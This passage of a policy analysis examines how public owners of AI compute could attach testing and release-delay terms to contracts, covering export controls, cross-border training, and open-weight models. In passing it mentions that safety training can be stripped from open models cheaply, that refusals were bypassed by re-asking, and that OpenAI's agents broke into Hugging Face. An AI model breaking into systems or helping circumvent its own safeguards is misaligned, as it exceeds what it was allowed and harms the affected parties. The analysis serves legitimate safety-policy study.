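A law could require every large compute provider to include the same testing clause in its contracts, which would answer the Hilti objection and stop developers from shopping for a lenient supplier. It could also put the same duty directly on developers that own their machines. A public owner could try the clause first and publish how long the tests took, what they found and how often the 30-day period delayed a release. That would give legislators evidence they rarely have when they choose a deadline.

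A public owner could also write the accord's promises into its contracts, so that a customer that dismissed its outside auditor would be in breach. That would work for OpenAI and Anthropic if they rented from the owner. Google and Meta signed the same accord, but enforcing it against them would probably take a law.

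## Can the terms follow development that moves abroad?

A contract can oblige a customer to submit its models for testing wherever it trains them, even abroad, but it binds nobody else.

Suppose a US public cloud has adopted the testing clause, and one of its US customers trains its next model on rented machines in Canada. Canadian law applies to the data center, but US law still applies to the company. The owner's power to impose requirements depends on which models its terms cover. A site rule does not cover the Canadian run. A contact rule applies again once the developer uses the owner's machines to answer users' questions with the finished model. A company rule applies throughout, but the owner would need an auditor with access to the Canadian invoices to learn about the run. If the developer moves all its work away and lets its contract expire, the owner can no longer require anything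 of it.

A public owner's safety terms don't bind a foreign developer that never rented from it, because the two have no contract. Chinese law governs DeepSeek's work in China, for example, and the EU's AI Act also applies if DeepSeek offers its models in the EU. A public owner could only offer DeepSeek compute that it wants, on the condition that DeepSeek accepts the safety terms. The owner's government might have stronger tools, such as export controls, but it can use those without owning a data center.

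A public owner may also buy data centers abroad. If Kuwait's fund completes its purchase of xScale, Kuwaiti law will govern the fund, and Irish, German, British and French law will govern the data centers. The fund could ask its tenants for any terms it would use at home, and a lease could specify that English law governs it. But the host country's mandatory rules would still apply, and its courts could order the owner to restore power to a tenant.

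In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft law that would give up some of the kingdom's authority by letting foreign states and companies operate data centers there under foreign law. A Saudi public owner that rented out machines in one of these data centers might have to enforce its safety terms under another country's rules.

### Where the AI chips are

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), argue that governments are better placed to impose rules on AI if the machines are in their territory. To find out which governments have this advantage, they listed every cloud region of six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of connected data centers in one area. They used the providers' websites and customer interfaces to record which of five types of Nvidia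 chip each region offered, and interviewed ten experts about the results.

| Place | Cloud regions | With AI chips | With H100s, the newest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 |
| China | 36 | 27 | 0 |
| European Union | 34 | 11 | 1 |
| Singapore | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| World | 187 | 101 | 9 |

Most countries had no cloud region. The census shows where customers could rent each type of chip, but not how many chips each region held, because providers keep those numbers secret. It also leaves out Google's own chips, smaller clouds and private clusters such as Meta's. The interviewees thought US regions generally had more chips of any given type, so a count of chips would probably show a larger US lead.

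In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%, though those clusters were only a fraction of the world total. The four largest sites on Epoch's mid-2026 list are all in the United States.

This distribution gives a US owner an advantage that a Saudi or French owner lacks. A developer that wants to avoid safety terms in Saudi Arabia can rent chips in the United States, which has the most, but one that wants to avoid US terms has to compete for a much smaller supply elsewhere, some of it in China.

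However, the location of AI computing capacity can change quickly. The UAE had no AI chips in any of its three cloud regions in October 2023. In May 2025 it announced a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 5 gigawatts, more than two and a half times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of that year.

### What it costs to move

Moving development to machines that already exist abroad is fairly easy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can send in about 27 minutes. Training data takes longer to send, but a developer can ship it on hard drives.

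Distance is only a limited obstacle to moving AI development abroad. A signal in optical fiber needs at least 110 milliseconds for the round trip between New York and Abu Dhabi. Someone who waits several seconds for an answer will hardly notice the delay, and no user is waiting during training. But the chips in one training run exchange results constantly, so a developer would normally have to move the whole run instead of splitting it between continents.

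Data rules hinder serving customers from abroad more than training abroad. EU law requires extra safeguards before personal data can go to a country without comparable protection, and hospitals, banks and governments often want their data kept in their own country. A developer could train abroad on public text and still need machines near those customers.

Building abroad is far slower than renting, as the wait for capacity at Oxagon shows. If each month of delay costs $50 million, as in the bargaining example, an 18-month wait would cost $900 million, nearly eight times the cost of complying with the safety terms. No developer would build abroad just to avoid the terms, but one that was going abroad anyway would avoid them at no extra cost.

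Cheap electricity is a weak reason to move abroad. A site that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a price 2 cents lower per kilowatt-hour saves about $175 million a year, while the chips for that site can cost $35 billion. Developers care more about how soon they can get the power, and the Gulf states can offer large sites with fewer delays than many US grids.

The US government also influences whether development can move abroad, because it controls exports of most advanced AI chips. A US company can install them in Canada, Britain or Japan without a license, but exporters need one for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, even when a US company will use the chips. In November 2026 the government extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026),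 recipients with a US parent are exempt in those five countries if the supplier files reports.

That exemption may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that President Trump has commented on possible restrictions on data centers that US companies run abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

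The best evidence that developers will rent across borders comes from China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top importers of such chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could apparently still rent time on them in neighboring countries. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *美眾院出手堵雲端漏洞 阻陸企遠端存取禁運AI晶片*, describes such rentals as a common source of computing for Chinese firms and one reason data centers are being built so quickly in the region.

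In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained a model there on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers.

These companies moved because they couldn't get enough of the best chips at home. A developer facing a safety term has a much weaker reason to leave, because it can have the chips if it accepts outside testing. The Southeast Asian cases show that training abroad is practical, but no developer is known to have moved a training run to escape a safety rule.

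Export controls also show how hard it is to find out who is using a machine. Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department spent months investigating before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it.

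### The US response

The United States has tried to regulate cross-border rental in four ways.

| Measure | What it does | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer proposal, January 2024 | Would make US cloud providers identify foreign customers and report some large training runs | Proposed; no final rule has appeared |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House on January 12, 2026; not the Senate |
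| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department | Introduced in the House |
| Commerce Department interim rule | Requires a license for chips in foreign data centers that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese and certain other companies | In force since November 19, 2026 |

The 2024 proposal comes closest to a customer check that a public owner might write. It rests on a 2021 order requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign persons who open or keep accounts (Justia, 2024). The duties would also apply to the providers' foreign resellers, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

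The proposal also sought to implement part of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later rescinded, by requiring reports when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), based on a copy from March 2025.

The Remote Access Security Act passed the House by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that it would amend export control law to let the Commerce Department license remote access and punish violations. The bill was still waiting in the Senate in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes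 it first. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers from both parties want to add chip restrictions, including a ban on remote access from China, to the annual defense bill.

The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill sponsored by Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, would allow providers to report what they suspect but not require them to, according to the news agency IANS (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

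Without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written a new rule and directed its release. The rule covers data centers outside the United States that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China, Russia, Iran or 19 other countries under US arms embargoes.

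The National Law Review estimates that the limit equals about 758 H100s. At 35% utilization, that many chips would take more than a year to reach the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold and about 12 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The rule therefore covers even clusters far too small to train a frontier model in a useful time. An operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's computing across linked sites, because BIS adds the sites together.

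The licensing duty also follows the chips after their sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can need new authorization if their owner starts renting them to a covered company. Patent law doesn't let a chip seller keep that kind of control, but export law gives it to a government, though only if the chips depend on that country's technology.

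A chip supplier must now obtain a foreign data center's checks on its customers, including who owns each one. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. At Oxagon, Nvidia would have to ask who rents from Nebius. A license can also be necessary when a customer with no Chinese owner uses the machines to train or supply models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

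These checks would give a public owner abroad much of the information it needs to apply safety terms. Humain, for example, could use the ownership records it would collect to decide which customers' contracts should include the testing clause.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain, because BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new authority. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited much of this business. A data center operator facing penalties for old contracts has good reason to dispute that claim in court.

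The new rule also leaves out data centers inside the United States, because their chips have not left the country. A Chinese company that rents chips there may still face other sanctions. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the provider to identify the company.

Nvidia has added its own conditions. It will not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited by ABP Live, and it will make some overseas clouds verify where their chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

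### Conditions on chips for G42 and Humain

The United States has already set terms for two state-linked compute providers in the Gulf, Humain and G42. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Its shareholders include Mubadala, the sovereign fund that set up MGX.

In October 2023 the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to most of the Middle East. American officials and members of Congress were concerned about G42's links to China, including its use of Huawei equipment. G42 sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove the equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. With the support of the American and Emirati governments, the two companies also signed an assurance agreement that committed them to secure, trusted and responsible development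 of AI. They have not published the full text.

The first licenses went through Microsoft. In December 2024 Axios reported that the US government had approved chip exports to a data center Microsoft operated in the UAE. The license reportedly required Microsoft to keep out staff of organizations headquartered in China and people from countries under US arms embargoes. When the two governments announced the 5-gigawatt campus in May 2025, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of US technology. The Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centers.

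On November 19, 2025, the department authorized G42 and Humain to buy chips themselves. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. BIS was to monitor compliance.

US law keeps the contents of export licenses confidential, so the exact conditions are unknown. The conditions that the governments and companies have disclosed cover the physical and digital protection of the chips, checks on customers and staff, measures to keep the technology from China, and reports to BIS. None of them requires anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, report an AI incident or delay a release. The closest is the commitment to responsible AI in Microsoft's agreement with G42, but the text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires anything specific.

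Some of the conditions would still improve safety as a side effect. For example, a data center that keeps intruders away from its chips also protects the models stored on them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone further by requiring licenses to export the weights of some advanced models. BIS never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

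Saudi Arabia and the UAE accepted the conditions because they could not get comparable chips in those numbers from anyone else. They will also need more chips. Humain aims for 3 gigawatts by 2030, nearly 29 times the roughly 105 megawatts that 35,000 chips draw at 3 kilowatts each. The US government can therefore set new terms each time Humain applies for a license.

The 35,000 GB300s already approved are a considerable amount. They equal about 119,000 H100s by the measure in US export rules, counting each GB300 as one chip, or a tenth of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A future license could require Humain to put the testing clause into every contract with a frontier developer. The United States would then be setting safety terms for the customers of a Saudi state company, including foreign developers that no US law on AI covers.

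This is legally possible but not a likely policy. The administration's June 2026 order ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, and US developers would object to a similar requirement imposed through a Saudi data center owner. Foreign developers might also refuse to hand a new model to a US government laboratory. A testing body that both governments trusted would make the clause easier to accept.

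### Could public owners agree on common terms?

If every public owner demanded the same tests, a developer couldn't use one owner's easier terms to bargain with another. But each owner would be tempted to relax its tests to win business, and the earlier figures suggest how much it could gain. Suppose compute is plentiful and two identical public owners compete for the developer that wants 50,000 chips for a year, a contract worth $876 million. If both have the same policy, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth $438 million on average.

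| Average revenue for owner A | Owner B keeps the terms | Owner B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Owner A keeps the terms | $438 million | None |
| Owner A drops the terms | $876 million | $438 million |

Owner A earns more by dropping the terms whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If both drop them, they earn the same as if both had kept them, and nobody tests the model. Threatening to drop one's own terms in retaliation doesn't help much, because the other side would lose only the safety benefit, and an owner that cares only about revenue would lose nothing.

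When compute is scarce, both owners can fill their data centers, so dropping the terms doesn't bring in more customers. An owner that dropped them could get the developer to pay at most an extra $115 million, the amount it would save on compliance, or 13% of the rent. A state that cared about safety might well turn that down. Public owners will therefore probably find it easier to agree during a shortage, and should settle the penalties before it ends.

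Governments have dealt with a similar problem in export finance. Many offer cheap loans to foreign buyers of their companies' goods, and each can win orders by lending on softer terms than the others. Since 1978 a group of mostly wealthy countries has followed common limits on these loans under an arrangement run through the OECD. A member that wants to offer softer terms must notify the others, who may match the offer. This removes much of the gain from undercutting. The arrangement is not legally binding, and China, now one of the largest lenders, never joined.

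A compute agreement could copy the notification rule. An owner that wanted to waive the testing clause for a customer would have to tell the others first, and they could then offer the same waiver. For that to work, the owners would need ways to detect secret waivers:

- A shared auditor could read each owner's contracts with large customers and confirm that the clause was there, without passing on prices.
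- Chip sales, import records and electricity use would show roughly how much computing each owner had, and therefore whether it had left a large customer off its list.
- When one developer rents from several owners, the auditor could compare its declarations to each of them.

The second of these is becoming easier, because Nvidia now wants some clouds to verify chip locations and Malaysia plans to require disclosure. But neither measure can show whether an owner enforced its terms after a failed test. To check that, the auditor would have to see the test reports and the owner's response. Some governments would refuse to allow this, particularly if their own security services used the same data center.

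Penalties are a harder problem because no public owner has authority over another. BIS has listed import restrictions and stricter licensing among the measures it might take against countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The United States could threaten the same measures against a state that undercut common safety terms. But it would then be judging its own competitors, and other states would want a say in the decision.

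Even if all public owners agreed on the same clause, developers could avoid it, because private companies own most of the world's AI compute. A developer could stay with its present supplier unless Amazon, Google and Microsoft adopted the clause too.

Common terms are easiest to set where governments own the machines together. EuroHPC sets the access rules for the EU's share of computing time on its supercomputers, so national centers can't undercut each other on that share. If the planned European gigafactories put the testing clause in the contracts for all their capacity, a developer would face the same terms at every site. Common terms are harder to agree on in the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the UAE are competing for the same customers and each has more to gain from being the easier place to build.

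## What can the terms do about open-weight and low-compute development?

A model is *open-weight* when its developer publishes its weights, which lets anyone with enough computing power run the model and change it. A public owner's safety terms can bind the developer until it publishes the weights. After that, the terms reach only users who rent computing power from the same owner.

### Before and after publication

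In pretraining, which has traditionally taken the most compute, a model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. If the developer does either stage on the public owner's machines, a contact rule covers the finished model, wherever the other stage took place. Mistral used EuroHPC's public supercomputer Leonardo to help train the open-weight model it published in 2023, and EuroHPC could have made outside testing a condition of access.

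Next the developer decides whether to publish the weights. Uploading them takes no AI chips, so a compute provider can't block the upload the way it can refuse to run a closed model. The provider can only penalize a developer that publishes without the required test, and the penalty can work only as a deterrent because nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded.

After a developer releases a model's weights, other people use and modify the model. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access, and it acknowledged that it would lose control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. The weights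 are now public, and Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and lists 37 compressed versions.

| Stage | What a term can require | What the owner can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the owner's machines | Security, outside testing, incident reports | Stop the job or close the account |
| Decision to publish | A test or a waiting period first | Penalize the developer afterwards |
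| Use or modification on the owner's machines | Filters for dangerous requests, incident reports | Stop the service |
| Use or modification anywhere else | Nothing | Nothing |

The third row covers companies that rent public machines to offer an open-weight model to their own customers. The owner could require these companies to screen requests. But the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can host these models, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI. A user who dislikes the filters can therefore switch to another host.

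The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, calls Chinese developers the global default for open-weight AI. A public owner's terms apply to them only if they rent from it, so whether they keep publishing their weights depends mostly on Beijing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping both encouraged openness and called for AI to be secure and controllable in a July speech. China has since proposed export controls that could limit open releases. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop the releases but isn't doing so now.

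### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models still lead, and several groups have measured by how much.

| What the test measured | Lag of the best open-weight models | Who measured it, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, across many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI, May |
| General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI, July |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months | AISI, July |
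| Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months | AISI, July |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September |
| Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October |

For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open model has to outscore the closed one rather than come within the margin of error. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The September and October results come from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's summary of its work on the subject.

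*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. AISI also had the models try to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. Through most of 2025, it had measured open-weight models as 6 to 10 months behind closed ones.

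CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, closely agreed, finding GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a closed model released four months earlier. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from the hacking results. The lag in biology, for example, may be different.

The true gap may be larger than these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. The gap also varies by test in Z.ai's own results. On CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% against 83.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 against Fable 5's 78.0.

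### What a training run costs

At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilization, as in the earlier examples, a dollar buys about 6.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so a run's price can be roughly estimated from its FLOP count. The table applies this rate to Epoch AI's FLOP estimates, the last two of which are speculative.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Open | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $5 million |
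| GLM-4.7 (December 2025) | Open | 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $7 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $9 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Closed | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $52 million |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $105 million |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Closed | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $790 million |

Two of these costs can be checked. DeepSeek estimated that its final training run cost $5.6 million, also assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI cites comments from Anthropic suggesting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Kimi K2.5, released five months after GPT-5, used about an eleventh of its compute and came within two points of its score on Epoch AI's index.

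Published costs don't all measure the same thing. Arcee, a US startup, committed $20 million to a 33-day run on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for its open-weight Trinity Large, according to VentureBeat. That is about $12 per chip-hour, well above the rate in the table even allowing for the faster chip, so it probably covers more than chip time. A developer also pays for much more than one run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* drew on the stock market filings of Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, and found that most of the compute goes to experiments and other research. This helps a public owner, because a developer whose final run costs $9 million still needs several times that much compute to develop the model.

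Fine-tuning costs far less. In 2025 a team that included Stanford researchers fine-tuned an existing open-weight model to make s1, which did better than OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $14 of chip time at the same rate. Removing safety training can be cheap too. The 2023 paper *BadLlama* reported doing so for a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Neither team paid for the pretraining, because the developers had published the weights.

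A safety term that applies only above a compute threshold would therefore miss much open-weight and low-compute development. All three open-weight models in the table fall below the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Z.ai says that every improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 came from post-training on the same base model. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4 without a new pretraining run that a provider could have noticed. A clause triggered by each publication of weights would have covered GLM-5.3, unlike one triggered by large new runs.

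### Three ways to need less compute

**Algorithmic efficiency.** As developers improve training methods, model designs and data selection, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If that continued, the ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. Across the confidence interval, the figure ranges from 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which would fit a small startup's budget, to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which would need a large startup's.

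The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it may not hold for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's index allows a rough check on more recent models. On that index, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the original GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the compute, 21 months later. This implies that the compute needed for a given score fell about threefold a year, close to the older estimate. However, one pair of models is weak evidence, and other techniques may explain part of the gain.

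Developers can train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called *distillation*. The s1 model, for example, learned from 1,000 questions with reasoning that a Google model had written. The new model's FLOP count doesn't include the compute that went into the stronger model. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation from its own models in the post-training of V4.

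Distillation from a competitor's model is harder to prove. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to the report, and nobody has confirmed the claim. There is no reliable public estimate of how much compute distillation saves at the frontier, because developers seldom disclose where their training data come from.

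Distillation probably shortens open models' lag more than it threatens closed models' lead, because the stronger model has to exist first. A public owner could use its security term to require closed developers on its machines to watch for customers who collect model answers in bulk. This would protect only the models of developers that signed the terms.

**Training across many small sites.** The chips in a training run normally have to be close together, but newer methods let sites exchange results less often, so slower connections are enough. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the training took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of Kimi K2.5's training compute and less than an eight-thousandth of Grok 4's.

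Frontier developers also link sites, but they use a few very large campuses that are easy to find, joined by fast private connections. It is unclear how far training over many small sites can scale. Larger projects of this kind have followed INTELLECT-1, though none is known to have produced a frontier model. If one did, a safety term would depend on the developer's declaration and an auditor's check of it.

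### How much time could the terms buy?

Large amounts of compute remain useful even as the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Frontier developers also benefit from better algorithms, and use the compute they save to train stronger models. Pilz, Heim and Brown wrote in a 2023 paper that a better algorithm lets more people reach an old level of ability, while the developers with the most compute usually reach the new level first. If so, a dangerous ability should normally appear first in a model from one of the largest developers, where a safety term might cover it.

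Running a model takes compute too. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which at one byte each would need the memory of ten H100s. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need 35. Anyone who wants to serve millions of people with such a model, or run thousands of copies at once, needs a large data center.

This part of the argument is much weaker for a single attacker. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the older closed models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet sent to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. In 2025, Epoch AI also found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

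The open models' lag gives a rough estimate of the time available to prepare:

preparation time = early access for testers + open models' lag

Under the testing clause, a government institute sees a closed frontier model 30 days before release. If an open-weight model matches it four to seven months after that release, the institute has five to eight months' warning. Software companies could use that time to fix flaws that the new model can find.

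Most of this lag would exist without any terms, because the leading developers keep their weights private anyway. The testing clause adds one month. The security term helps protect the rest, since a thief who published stolen weights could end the lag in a day, but nobody knows how much the term lowers the risk of theft.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The ability first appears at a developer bound by the terms.** If the chance of this equals the 15% coverage in the starting case, the expected gain from the testing clause falls from 30 days to about four and a half.
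- **The lag for the dangerous ability resembles the measured one.** AISI says that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the big jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The wait for those abilities could be longer than seven months.
- **Early warning leads to action.** The institute must be able to tell the people who can fix the problem, and they must have the staff to do it.

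A rule that delays an open release gains the shorter of two periods, either the delay itself or the wait until a developer outside the terms publishes an equally capable model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and Moonshot promised the weights of Kimi K3 by July 27. The Decoder reports that the British and US institutes later found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking. If a term had held back GLM-5.2 for 90 days and Moonshot had kept to its date, the delay would have gained about 41 days.

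### Should the terms forbid, delay or test open releases?

Researchers outside the big companies need open weights for some of their safety work, because they can see only a closed model's answers. AISI says its Model Transparency team depends on such access. Hospitals and companies can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw it. Hosts that offer the same model compete on price, which the Manhattan Institute says pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

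Forbidding open releases could also concentrate power, which is a greater concern when a state owns the compute. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models help prevent top-down control, which could let a government interfere with access to information or services. A government that owned much of the country's compute and also forbade open releases could decide which models its citizens used. The Cato Institute is libertarian and opposes most regulation on principle, but this worry doesn't depend on libertarian views.

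Open weights can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company investigated with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 because safeguards had stopped leading US models from helping. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both are partly right, because defenders gain most from an open model when they can act quickly, which is much easier for a technology company than for a hospital.

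**A ban on open release** would give up most of these benefits for little protection. Developers that want to publish would rent elsewhere, and the owner would lose the chance to have their models tested. In the United States, a ban would also carry the greatest legal risk. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, whether or not weights count as speech. There is a case for stopping the release of a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, if no public model already can. A decision that serious should be made under a statute that covers every developer, and a court should be able to review it.

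**A delay** in releasing the weights only postpones the benefits. It does little harm to researchers and competitors if it lasts weeks, and it gives security companies time to use the model before attackers can. It stops being useful once an equally capable model is public.

**A testing rule** is the least burdensome option and helps the owner judge whether a delay is worthwhile. It would also cover open models, which the US government's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly don't yet include. But a test of an open-weight model must include a version without its safeguards, because some users will remove them. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and says that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse a model's refusal training.

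The best term for a public owner combines testing with a short delay that applies only after a bad result. The developer would submit the model 30 days before publishing any weights, including those of a new version of an old model. The testers would compare it with models anyone can already download. If it added little, the developer could publish on schedule. If it made serious attacks much easier, the developer would wait up to 60 more days while vetted security teams used it, as Z.ai's partners did. The developer could publish sooner if an equally capable model appeared elsewhere.

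A public owner could also reward open releases. The Manhattan Institute proposes some antitrust protection for AI companies that publish capable models on a regular schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations. A public owner could offer free or cheaper computing on the same condition, and open-weight developers have more reason than most to accept. Kimi K2.5's final run would have cost about $9 million at the rental rate used here, so a sovereign fund could pay for ten such runs for less than the cost of one GPT-5.
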